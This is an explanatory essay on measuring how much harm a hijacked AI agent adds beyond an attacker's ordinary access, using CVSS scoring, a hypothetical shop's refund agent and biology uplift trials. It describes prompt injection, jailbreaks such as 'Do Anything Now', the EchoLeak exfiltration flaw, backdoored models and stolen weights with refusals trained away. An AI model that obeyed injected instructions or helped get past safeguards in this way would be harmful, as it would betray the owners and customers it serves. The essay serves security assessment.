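# Scoring a hijacked AI component by what it adds to an attacker's ordinary access

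## What counts as a compromised AI component and as ordinary access

Many companies now run AI models as parts of larger systems. A chatbot answers customers, an assistant sorts an employee's mail, and an agent, a model that can act through software tools, books travel or changes code. An AI component is a model of this kind together with the tools and credentials it can use. Attackers sometimes take over these components. If a hijacked component does harm, investigators have to work out how much of the harm is due to the hijack. Most attackers already have other resources, such as an account with the same service, a search engine, another model or a job at the company they are attacking, and could have done some of the damage with those alone.

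In a hypothetical online shop, a customer-service agent can read every order in the database and issue refunds of up to $200. An outsider chatting with the agent may see only their own orders, and may ask for a refund but not grant one. Retailers do run assistants like this, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports that the firm Rein Security found a string of flaws in a major retailer's assistant. If an outsider hijacked the hypothetical shop's agent and got $200 and a copy of a stranger's order, the shop could see what it lost but couldn't easily tell how much the hijack contributed, because people also talk shops into undeserved refunds without touching any AI.

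### The vocabulary of attack and permission

Defining a compromised AI component and ordinary access starts with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can already do. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classes *threat modeling* as a kind of risk assessment that covers both the attacker's side and the defender's. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model for agents built on large language models (LLMs). Its attackers want to steal data or make the agent act wrongly. They can write prompts, plant content where the agent will read it, or contaminate the agent's memory, but they typically cannot read other users' private data. This last assumption fixes part of the comparison with ordinary access, because it states what the attacker lacks before the attack.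 It would be false for a warehouse clerk with a login to the order database, so the component's score would be different.

A principal is a person or program that holds permissions and can author instructions or data. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) counts users and other agents as principals, but counts a document or database only through whoever wrote its contents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition with five layers, from the human user through the organization that deploys the agent, the main agent and its sub-agents to the tools. The narrower definition is enough for the shop. The owner, the agent and each customer are principals, and so is whoever writes a complaint email, though the email itself is not.

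Privileges are the permissions a principal holds. Siu and colleagues represent them as a graph, in which an arrow runs from user A to user A's calendar but not to user B's. In the shop, an arrow runs from the outsider to the outsider's own orders, and arrows run from the agent to all orders. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether that person may have what they ask for. The outsider's login proves that they are a customer, but it does not determine whether they may read another customer's order.

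Some lines between principals are security boundaries, which the owner of a system promises to enforce, so crossing one counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft publishes a list of these boundaries for Windows. It includes the line between two users of the same machine, which is much like the line between two customers of the shop. Microsoft deliberately leaves out some lines that look like boundaries, such as the one between administrator and kernel, the core of the operating system, because an administrator can already disable security features and uninstall security updates. An attacker who starts as administrator and reaches the kernel has not crossed a boundary that Microsoft promises to enforce and, by Microsoft's reasoning, has gained little.

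Severity also differs from risk. Severity is how bad one flaw is, while risk combines severity with likelihood (how probable an attack is) and exposure (how much an attack could reach). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes the core of this definition from an older international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's 0-to-10 scale for flaws, covers severity alone, and the US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Suppose the shop's agent will show any order to anyone who phrases the request in a certain way. The flaw is as severe on a test server with ten made-up orders as on the live site, but it carries much risk only on the live site.

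### Four kinds of compromise

An AI component is compromised, or hijacked, when an attacker gains control over what it does or outputs, or obtains the component itself, against the wishes of its owner or user. This can happen in four ways, which give the attacker quite different things.

The most familiar way to compromise a component is prompt injection, in which the component treats text from an outsider as an instruction. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces the weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types into the chat. In an indirect one, the attacker changes a web page, email or document that the component will read later, perhaps while working for somebody else. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh,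 2026) points out that indirect attacks scale without extra effort, since one doctored document affects every system that reads it.

An attacker can also steal an account or a key. The model may then behave exactly as its designers intended but follow the wrong person's instructions. The attacker's gain depends on whose credential was stolen. A customer's password gives access to that customer's orders, while the agent's own database credential gives access to every customer's orders. An attacker who holds the agent's credential may no longer need the model.

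A tampered or poisoned model is already compromised when the shop unknowingly installs it, before anyone attacks the shop. Attackers may slip material into a developer's training data or offer a doctored model for others to build on. Either method can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular word or phrase. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning (further training for a specific use) and additional safety training.

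Theft of model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds, differs from the other kinds of compromise because the shop's agent keeps working as before. The thief has not read any orders or received any refunds, but has a private copy of the model to study or retrain. Vassilev and colleagues write that extracting a model is often a step toward other attacks, because an attacker who knows the weights can mount stronger ones. They also note that people who can modify a model's weights can remove its refusals. Most of the harm from stolen weights therefore happens later and elsewhere, which makes it hard to attribute.

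### Alignment bypass and capability abuse

McHugh observes that security writers use "privilege escalation" to mean both alignment bypass and capability abuse, which call for different comparisons but can occur in the same attack. In alignment bypass, an attacker gets a model to answer requests that its training or its operator's instructions would have it refuse. McHugh's example is the "Do Anything Now" prompt, an instruction to a chatbot to play a character without rules. In capability abuse, an attacker gets an agent to misuse permissions it already has, and may not have to overcome any refusal. His example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an outsider use an email to extract data Copilot was already allowed to read.

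An alignment bypass gives the attacker text, so the natural check is whether they could have got equally useful text elsewhere. Capability abuse gives them someone's data or money, so the check is whether they had any right to it or another way to get it. Jailbreaking the shop's agent into writing rude poems is a compromise, because the owner did not want it, but it leaves the permission graph unchanged.

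This distinction does not map well onto direct and indirect injection. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) stresses that the person giving the command in a jailbreak or a direct injection is a genuine, logged-in user. The violation lies in what that user asks for. In an indirect injection, the command comes from a source with no authority to give one. But a logged-in user can want either a forbidden answer or a forbidden action. Vassilev and colleagues list manipulating an agent's tools among the aims of direct attacks. The shop's outsider belongs in that category, as a real customer who uses the proper chat window to try to act with the agent's permissions instead of their own.

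Under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's formal test, an action escalates privilege if any principal who influenced it lacks permission for that action. The test flags an agent that shows an outsider a stranger's order at the outsider's request. Applied naively, it also flags a legitimate refund, because the customer's message influenced the refund and customers cannot issue refunds. To prevent that, the shop would first have to write down that a customer may trigger a refund on their own order under stated conditions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt accept that their defense can block legitimate tasks. For the accounting here, nobody can tell what an outsider gained until the shop has decided what outsiders may cause the agent to do.

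### What the attacker could do anyway

Ordinary access is whatever the attacker can do with the component, or with the world around it, without compromising anything. It comes in several forms:

- A free or paid account with the AI service. Whatever the model gives an account holder without trickery is ordinary, even if the account holder means to do harm with it.
- Openly downloadable models. Anyone can lawfully download the weights of these models and retrain them, which is the same kind of control that a thief of secret weights obtains, though over a different and perhaps weaker model.
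- Public information, including search results, manuals and data that earlier breaches have already spilled.
- Tools with no AI in them. For the shop, the telephone may matter most: an outsider can ring the human staff and lie.
- Access the attacker already has as an insider. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt note that an adversary "may use authority it already holds", in which case the attack can be harmful without any escalation.

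Ordinary access can overlap with compromise. An account on a public chatbot is ordinary access, but jailbreaking the chatbot through that account is a compromise. If a downloadable model would have given the same answer without a jailbreak, the jailbreak is still a compromise but adds almost nothing to what the attacker could already get.

### The subtraction

The baseline is the situation without the compromise, and marginal harm is what remains after subtracting it:

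marginal harm = expected harm with the compromise − expected harm in the baseline

Expected harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, an attempt to hijack the shop's agent works half the time and yields one $200 refund, for an expected loss of $100. Without the hijack, the same outsider would have falsely claimed that a $200 parcel never arrived. The shop's staff pay 30% of such claims, for an expected loss of $60, so the marginal harm of the hijack is $40. At a stricter shop, where staff pay only 5% of false claims, the baseline falls to $10 and the marginal harm rises to $90, though the hijack is identical. The stranger's order has to be counted separately, because its baseline is close to zero for the outsider but equals the entire loss for the clerk who can open the order database at will.

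Most disputes concern the second term, because it describes events that never took place, whereas the first leaves traces such as a refund ledger or a chat log. Assessments of new AI models have the same problem. Developers often report marginal risk, the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they choose very different baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* says marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. That may well be true once everyone agrees on a baseline, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already warned that the right baseline was unclear for many AI risks. It also recommended stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from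 heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Likewise, a hijack that doubles a trivial loss adds little harm.

Baselines from that literature need adjusting for hijacked components. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk of various cyberattacks assuming AI plays no significant part, and then estimates how much risk AI adds. The baseline for a hijack still includes the AI agent, with the same permissions and faults, and removes only the attacker's control over it. If the shop's agent pays $200 to anyone who complains politely, the outsider can get the money without hijacking it, so the loss belongs in the baseline.

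## Counterfactual uplift: harm compared with the attacker's best alternative

Marginal harm depends on the baseline, and most attackers have more than one thing they could do instead. The outsider who would otherwise have lied about a parcel could also have rung the shop's staff, or complained to the agent until it gave in. Counterfactual uplift compares the hijack with whichever remaining option suits the attacker best. For one class of attackers, meaning people with similar access, skills and aims:

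uplift = expected harm with the compromise − expected harm under the best remaining option

Adding up the uplifts of all classes gives the total for the component.

The attacker's best alternative is the option they would prefer without the hijack, after weighing the money against the effort and the risk of getting caught. Uplift is the harm to the victim from the hijack minus the harm to the victim from that alternative. A refund fraudster could perhaps do the shop more damage by knocking its website offline, but that wouldn't make the fraudster any money, so it doesn't belong in the fraudster's baseline, though it might well belong in a vandal's. If the attacker prefers the best alternative to the hijack, they have no reason to carry out the hijack, and the uplift is zero.

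The hijack should be compared with the attacker's best alternative, not with no attack at all, because fraudsters generally try another method when one fails. The shop can also use this comparison to estimate what a repair is worth. Fixing the agent doesn't save everything the hijackers were taking, because some of them will get money another way.

Lawyers use a similar test for causation, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* applies to AI: "but for the model, would the harm have occurred?" For a hijack, the test is whether the harm would have occurred without the attacker's control over the agent. The legal test requires a yes or no answer, which suits a court looking at one past loss. Uplift can also account for probabilities, such as a 10% chance that the harm would have occurred anyway.

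### A year of refund fraud

Suppose, again with invented figures, that fraudsters make 1,000 attempts on the shop each year, each for a $200 refund. Ordinary chat with the agent, even with lying, works 2% of the time and costs the shop $4,000. A hijacked agent pays out 30% of the time and costs the shop $60,000, which is $56,000 more than chat. If the same people could instead phone the human staff and succeed 10% of the time, they would take $20,000 without using the agent, so the hijack would add $40,000.

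When the number of attempts and the sums are equal on both sides, the formula reduces to attempts × amount × (hijack success rate − best alternative's success rate). Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change to the example | Loss with the hijack | Loss under the best alternative | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Hijack works 15% of the time | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
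| Telephone works 5% of the time | $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Telephone works 20% of the time | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Chat works 4% of the time | $60,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Telephone refunds average $500 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Hijackers can make 5,000 attempts | $300,000 | $20,000 | $280,000 |

Halving the hijack's success rate cuts the uplift by three-quarters, while halving the telephone's success rate raises the uplift by a quarter. The chat rate makes no difference unless chat becomes a better alternative than the telephone. An investigator can therefore ignore the weaker alternatives but has to be fairly sure which one is strongest. If human staff could grant refunds above the agent's $200 limit, the uplift would shrink a lot, even if they were no easier to fool.

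The number of attempts matters most if the hijack changes it. Success rates cannot exceed 100%, so with 1,000 attempts the uplift is at most $180,000. The number of attempts has no similar cap and can grow until the shop runs out of money or notices. A fraudster on the telephone can handle one call at a time, whereas a script that hijacks the agent can run all night. An analysis that fixes the number of attempts, as the first six rows do, leaves out this increase.

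The uplift can also rise without the hijack getting worse. If the shop trains its telephone staff until only 2% of false claims succeed, the hijack's uplift goes from $40,000 to $56,000. The training alone saves nothing, because fraudsters still use the agent and take $60,000. Fixing only the agent reduces the loss to $20,000, and doing both reduces it to $4,000. A high uplift is therefore a good reason to repair the component, but a rise in uplift doesn't by itself mean that security has worsened.

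Splitting the attackers into classes changes the total. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 attempts come from people who could telephone, and 400 from people abroad who don't speak the staff's language and have only the chat. The first group's uplift is $24,000 and the second's is $22,400, for a total of $46,400. If instructions for the hijack then spread and draw in 200 attempts by people who would not otherwise have tried fraud, the baseline for those attempts is zero and all $12,000 of the loss counts as uplift. An employee who can already approve refunds without a second person adds no uplift. Using one average attacker hides these differences, and newcomers are especially easy to miss because they don't appear in any record of past fraud.

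A ratio would obscure it too: tripling the telephone loss adds $40,000 at this shop but only $400 at a market stall with ten attempts a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends absolute terms and gives a sample threshold that limits, in percentage points, how much AI may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

### Marginal risk in AI policy

The same subtraction entered AI policy through an argument over openly downloadable, or open, models. Critics feared that criminals would misuse them, and defenders replied that criminals could already do most of those things. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked what marginal risk open models pose beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Borrowing from threat modeling in computer security, they set out six steps for assessing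 it. The steps carry over to the shop without much strain:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. At the shop these are outsiders who want refunds and have a chat window.
2. Describe the existing risk, which for the shop is mostly fraud by telephone.
3. Describe the existing defenses. Kapoor and colleagues mention spam filters and criminal law; the shop has a $200 limit on the agent's refunds.
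4. Give evidence of marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what the second and third steps already cover.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk. The shop could make a human approve each refund.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as the guess that fraudsters make 1,000 attempts.

The fifth step accounts for how long the hijack lasts, which the uplift formula leaves out. The uplift reaches $40,000 only if the hijack works all year. If the shop notices the hijack and stops it within a week, the uplift is under $800.

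Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against the six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete. All seven had identified a threat at least in part, but the four on spear-phishing (scam emails tailored to one person), cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity gave no evidence of marginal risk. Several also left out existing defenses or their own assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models have increased the risk. Their clearest example is biosecurity, where an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet.

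They worked through two kinds of misuse themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown criminals succeeding with open ones. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let non-experts produce pictures of a particular person far more easily than photo-editing software did. The framework can therefore lead to a finding of considerable risk, which the biosecurity example alone might leave in doubt. The low estimate for software flaws dates from early 2024, though, and explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

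Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the added risk, and doesn't cover risks nobody has thought of. The first gap hardly matters here, because a hijack brings its victim no benefits to weigh. They also allow baselines other than the status quo. An analyst may compare an open release with a closed one, but must then find out how well the closed model's safeguards work. Similarly, the value of an ordinary chatbot account to an attacker depends on how much help the attacker can actually get from it, which may be more than the chatbot's owner intends.

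### Splitting the uplift into factors

Kapoor and colleagues left the fourth step in words. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* puts numbers on it for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In each case, four factors multiply to give the expected damage per year:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

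The researchers estimated every factor both without and with AI. They divided the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The shop's 30% could be the product of a 60% chance that the agent accepts the attacker's instruction and a 50% chance that the refund then gets past a fraud check. If a better check let through only 20% of these refunds, the product would fall to 12% and the uplift relative to the telephone to $4,000, even though the agent's chance of accepting the instruction would still be 60%.

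The researchers calculated separate kinds of uplift from these factors. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attempts, which is the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker. Target uplift is the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims. The researchers had no simple formula for this, so they compared results for small and large targets.

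The damage credited to each factor depends on which factor is changed first. In the last row of the shop's table, the hijack raises the success rate from 10% to 30% and the attempts from 1,000 to 5,000. Changing the success rate first adds $40,000, and the extra attempts then add $240,000. In the other order, the attempts add $80,000 and the success rate adds $200,000. The researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. They applied it to the logarithm of the damage, which turns multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters and each factor's share depends only on how many times it grew. The success rate tripled and the attempts rose fivefold, so the success rate gets about 41% of the credit and the attempts about 59%.

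With the best AI available in late 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. None of the four factors had the largest effect in every scenario. In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The researchers attributed this partly to a belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to how their estimators had handled uncertainty.

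There is some reason to doubt those estimators. Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached gave figures, and only for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They gave their estimates in two rounds with a discussion in between, which is called a Delphi study. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts, and one human checked for implausible answers. In the scenario with both kinds of estimate, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were sometimes 70% lower, and the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The humans also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities. The shop's table had the same weakness, since volume can matter most and is the input people are worst at guessing. The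 researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The records behind the no-AI baseline are thin because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet about attacks. A more basic problem for scoring a hijack is that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, whether they got past a closed model's safeguards or altered an open one. That assumption is sensible for estimating what AI adds to crime, but it doesn't separate a compromise from ordinary access, as a score for a hijack must.

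### What trials with people have measured

Researchers can estimate one of the four factors, the chance of success per attempt, by experiment instead of guessing. In an uplift trial, they divide volunteers into groups, called arms, and give an AI model to only some of the arms. They then compare how well the arms do at a task that resembles part of an attack. Nearly all published trials concern biology, where the fear is that a model could help an amateur do what used to require an expert.

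Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported it in the system card it published with the models in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had one of the two models with its safeguards removed. Outside graders gave the control group an average score of 25% (±13 points), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (±11) and the Opus 4 group 63% (±13). Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

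Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The company judged 2.53 too close to rule out the danger and released the model with stricter protections. That caution seems right because the ratio is so uncertain. If the control group's true average were 38%, the top of its range, the same Opus 4 score would give a ratio of about 1.7; at 12%, the ratio would be above 5. In absolute terms, Opus 4 added 38 points to the score of a written plan, which is very different from raising anyone's chance of carrying out a plan by 38 points.

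A far larger trial of hands-on work found much less uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks modeled on work with viruses, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Five people in the internet arm (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with four in the AI arm (5.2%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models greatly reducing novices' success or more than doubling it.

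The trial was too small for such a difficult sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They then pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. These results suggest a modest benefit from mid-2025 models and make a very large one for beginners unlikely. They are weaker evidence about later models or people who are better at using them. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

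The results differ again for biology tasks done on a computer, which require no lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and just over 17% with them, a gain of some 12 percentage points and a ratio nearer 3.4. The gain was large and fairly certain, but the assisted novices still got most answers wrong.

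These results conflict less than they appear to, because writing a plan, answering hard questions and growing cells are different tasks. Help with the first two may do little for someone who can't keep cells alive. None of the trials measured how many people would attempt an attack or how much harm a successful one would do, so a ratio from any of them can supply only one of the four factors.

Uplift trials also cover only certain classes of attacker. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) explain that their trial at Amazon left out skilled people, who can already do much of the work without AI, and in most domains complete beginners, who couldn't act on good advice. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In terms of the formula, the researchers expected both groups to have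 an uplift close to zero. That assumption is reasonable for deciding whether to release a model to the public, but a threat modeller summing over all classes would need to check it, particularly for experts, to whom AI might give speed more than knowledge.

### The control arm that a hijack needs

In these trials, the control arm represents the attacker's alternative as a world without AI models. Anthropic said it needed to compare AI with the "most easily accessible alternative", which it took to be the internet. But the most accessible alternative may not be the best one, and by 2025 another company's chatbot was about as easy to reach as a search engine. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on both devices and the network, including the AI summaries that search engines now show, to keep them out of the control arm. Anthropic discloses in its system card that it measures success against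 the tools available in 2023. Which date to choose, and how the baseline changes as other models improve, is a separate problem.

The control group for a hijack should have ordinary access to the AI rather than no AI, since the attacker already has an ordinary account. The uplift from a jailbreak is the difference between results with the model's safeguards removed and results with them in place. In Anthropic's figures, the internet group scored 25% and the group with an unsafeguarded Opus 4 scored 63%. If a third group, using Opus 4 with its safeguards on, had scored 45%, then 20 of the 38 points between the first two groups would have come from ordinary access and only 18 from removing the safeguards. The uplift from the compromise would have been about 38 points if the safeguards had blocked everything useful, and about zero if they had blocked nothing useful.

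The trials mix these two parts in different proportions. Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards altogether. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers) turned off. In the computer-based trial, the models kept at least some protection. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*, a summary of that trial, reports that the barrier to expert knowledge narrowed "despite existing model safeguards". The 12-point gain in that trial therefore mostly measures ordinary access and belongs in the baseline for a jailbreak, even though it looks like the sort of number people quote as the harm a jailbreak does.

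At least one trial seems to have included a model both with and without its safeguards. Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts worked in three arms with Claude 3, in its normal form and in a "helpful-only" form without the training to refuse. It found no significant uplift. But each arm had only about ten people, and if a model adds little to begin with, removing its safeguards can't add much either. The result provides almost no evidence about the far stronger models of 2026.

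In the Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants write plans with public tools, with an unreleased model, or first with one and then with the other. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. The model's added help crossed the researchers' threshold in only one of the four weapon domains, the radiological. Amazon then strengthened the model's safeguards and repeated the test, and the help no longer crossed the threshold. Comparing the same system before and after it was protected is close to what scoring a hijack requires. But a hijack's uplift is the difference between those two results, and the researchers don't give its size. They report only that the model passed the second test.

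A jailbroken model can also be less capable than one whose safeguards were removed in a laboratory. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get a protected model to answer eight forbidden questions. Of the 339 people who got past the protections on the first question, only four managed all eight, after an average of about 50 hours each. The extracted answers usually contained less than those of a helpful-only model. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored about 4.8 on the graders' scale and the helpful-only answers about 7.0. Part of that gap arises because the rules let participants move on as soon as an answer passed. Anthropic also cites an internal uplift trial of one particular jailbreak as further evidence that even successful jailbreaks can make a model much less capable.

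A trial with a helpful-only model therefore probably gives an upper estimate of the uplift from most jailbreaks. It is a much better match for an attacker who has stolen the weights and trained away the refusals. The calculation should also include the 50 hours, because needing that much time could make another option the attacker's best one.

A few researchers have begun to measure the effect of safeguards. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) measures what an extra safeguard adds to biology assistants beyond those the model's provider has already built in. Two set-ups with Anthropic's Opus looked suitably selective, but the selectivity came from the provider's side, and the extra safeguard changed the result by only −4.3 and 0.0 points. The paper does not claim that this reduced biological risk. It still helps correct the habit of crediting a whole system's behavior to its newest part,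 which can happen with safeguards as easily as with hijacks.

A trial of an agent that acts by itself could need fewer people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least three conditions for uplift studies: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether the person contributes anything or just passes on what the model produces. In the shop, the hijacked agent issues the refund, and the attacker contributes little beyond the opening message. The owner could run the honest and the hijacked agent a thousand times each on a copy of the system, without recruiting anybody, and measure both success rates to within a few percentage points. Measuring the success rate by telephone would still require people, because somebody has to ring the staff with a false claim and see whether they pay.

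## Privileges gained: comparing access before and after the attack

Few owners of AI components will pay people to phone their staff with false claims, so they will seldom know how often an attacker's best alternative succeeds. Permissions are easier to check, because the shop has to decide who may read which orders and who may issue refunds, and it can look up what it decided. The privilege delta, which relies on such records, is the permissions an attacker has after an attack minus those held before it. An outsider who hijacks the shop's agent gains the ability to read strangers' orders and issue refunds of up to $200, while a clerk who can already open the order database gains only the ability to issue the refunds.

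### The delta rule in CVSS

Security analysts already make this subtraction when they rate ordinary software flaws. In the user guide for CVSS version 3.1, FIRST (2019), the US nonprofit that owns CVSS, instructs analysts to compare an attacker's privileges before and after using a flaw and score only the increase. Analysts rate the increase as none, low or high for each of three kinds of impact: confidentiality (the attacker reads something), integrity (the attacker changes something) and availability (the system slows down or stops).

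Suppose anyone with an ordinary account can read all the data in a system, and a flaw lets them change the data as well. Analysts record their choices in a line of abbreviations called a vector, which here would be:

AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N

The first four entries describe how hard the attack is. It works over a network, is not complex, and needs only low privileges and no help from another user. S:U means the harm stays under one security authority, such as a single operating system. The last three entries are the impacts. The confidentiality impact is none, even though the attacker can read everything, because they could already do so before the attack.

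The score adds a number for ease of attack to a number for impact. Each entry has a fixed weight, and the four weights in this vector give 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or about 2.84, for ease of attack. The impact formula is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

CVSS gives a high impact a weight of 0.56, a low one 0.22 and none 0. If only integrity is rated high, the impact subscore is 3.60 and the total is 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5. An analyst who also counted the read access the attacker already had would get an impact subscore of 5.18 and a score of 8.1, wrongly moving the flaw from the medium band (4.0 to 6.9) to the high one (7.0 to 8.9).

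Under a second, less noticed clause in the guide, when an impact rises from one level to another, analysts enter the final level, not the difference between the two. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) keeps both rules and illustrates the second with an attacker who starts with partial access to restricted information (low) and ends with access to all of it (high). The analyst enters high, the "end game" value.

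The shop's outsider is such a case, if their own orders count as partial access. They could read only their own orders before the hijack and can read everyone's afterwards. Confidentiality is therefore high, and with the other entries unchanged, the score is 6.5. An analyst who subtracted the earlier low access from the later high access and entered low would get only 4.3. That score would be absurd for an attacker who began with two or three orders out of thousands, so the clause gives a sensible result here.

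CVSS gives a less sensible result for a regional manager who could already read 40% of the orders and uses the hijack to read the rest. The manager's final level is also high, so the score is again 6.5. The clerk, who could already read all the orders, gains no read access and scores 0 for it. CVSS offers nothing in between, because the subtraction only determines whether an impact counts, not how large the gain is. A threat modeller who needs the size of the gain has to count the orders separately.

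The refunds add a low integrity impact because the agent's limit caps each one. This brings the outsider's score to 7.1. CVSS can't express the amount of money more precisely. FIRST lists monetary losses and the number of customers affected among the factors organizations must weigh outside the score.

These differences can cost a company money. The payment card industry adopted CVSS in its security standard in 2007. According to FIRST, merchants who process cards must show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or higher. A flaw that adds nothing to what its user could already do should score 0 and need no urgent repair.

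### What a stolen password is worth

Some hijacks give the attacker a password or key instead of an immediate permission, and the privileges gained then depend on what the attacker can reach with it. FIRST gives two examples in which a flaw reveals a machine's administrator password.

In the first example, a stranger on the internet sends a request to a web server, and the server returns the password. The analyst has no evidence that the stranger can reach a login prompt, so FIRST counts only the loss of the secret. It rates the confidentiality impact high and the other two impacts none, for a score of 7.5. In the second example, someone with an ordinary account on the machine gets the same password from the operating system. This person can log out and log back in as administrator, so all three impacts are high and the score is 7.8.

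The totals are close only because the stranger's attack is easier to carry out. Ease of attack adds 3.9 points to the first score and 1.8 to the second, while impact adds 3.6 to the first and 5.9 to the second. If the stranger could also reach a login prompt, all three impacts would be high and the first score would rise to 9.8.

At the shop, the equivalent secret is the key the agent uses to open the order database. If the database accepts connections only from the shop's own network, an outsider who gets the agent to reveal the key can't use it, but a warehouse worker on that network can use it to get every order. FIRST tells analysts to count only outcomes they are confident the attacker can achieve. This prevents wild guesses, but it also means that an investigator who never checks where the key works will arrive at the lower score.

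Attackers who lack the access that one flaw requires can sometimes get it through another. FIRST lets analysts score a chain of flaws as a whole by combining the ease of the first with the impact of the last. In its example, one flaw lets a stranger run code on a machine, with limited effects, if a user does something to help. Another lets anyone with an ordinary account on the machine take it over completely. The formula scores these flaws 6.3 and 7.8 separately and 8.8 as a chain. FIRST asks analysts to publish the separate scores beside the combined one. If a hijacked agent was the first link and a badly protected server the second, readers can then see that the 8.8 does not come from the agent alone.

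### Harm outside the hijacked system

An agent does much of its work in other systems. The shop's agent looks up orders in a database and instructs a payment company to send money, so a hijack may leave the agent's own server unchanged.

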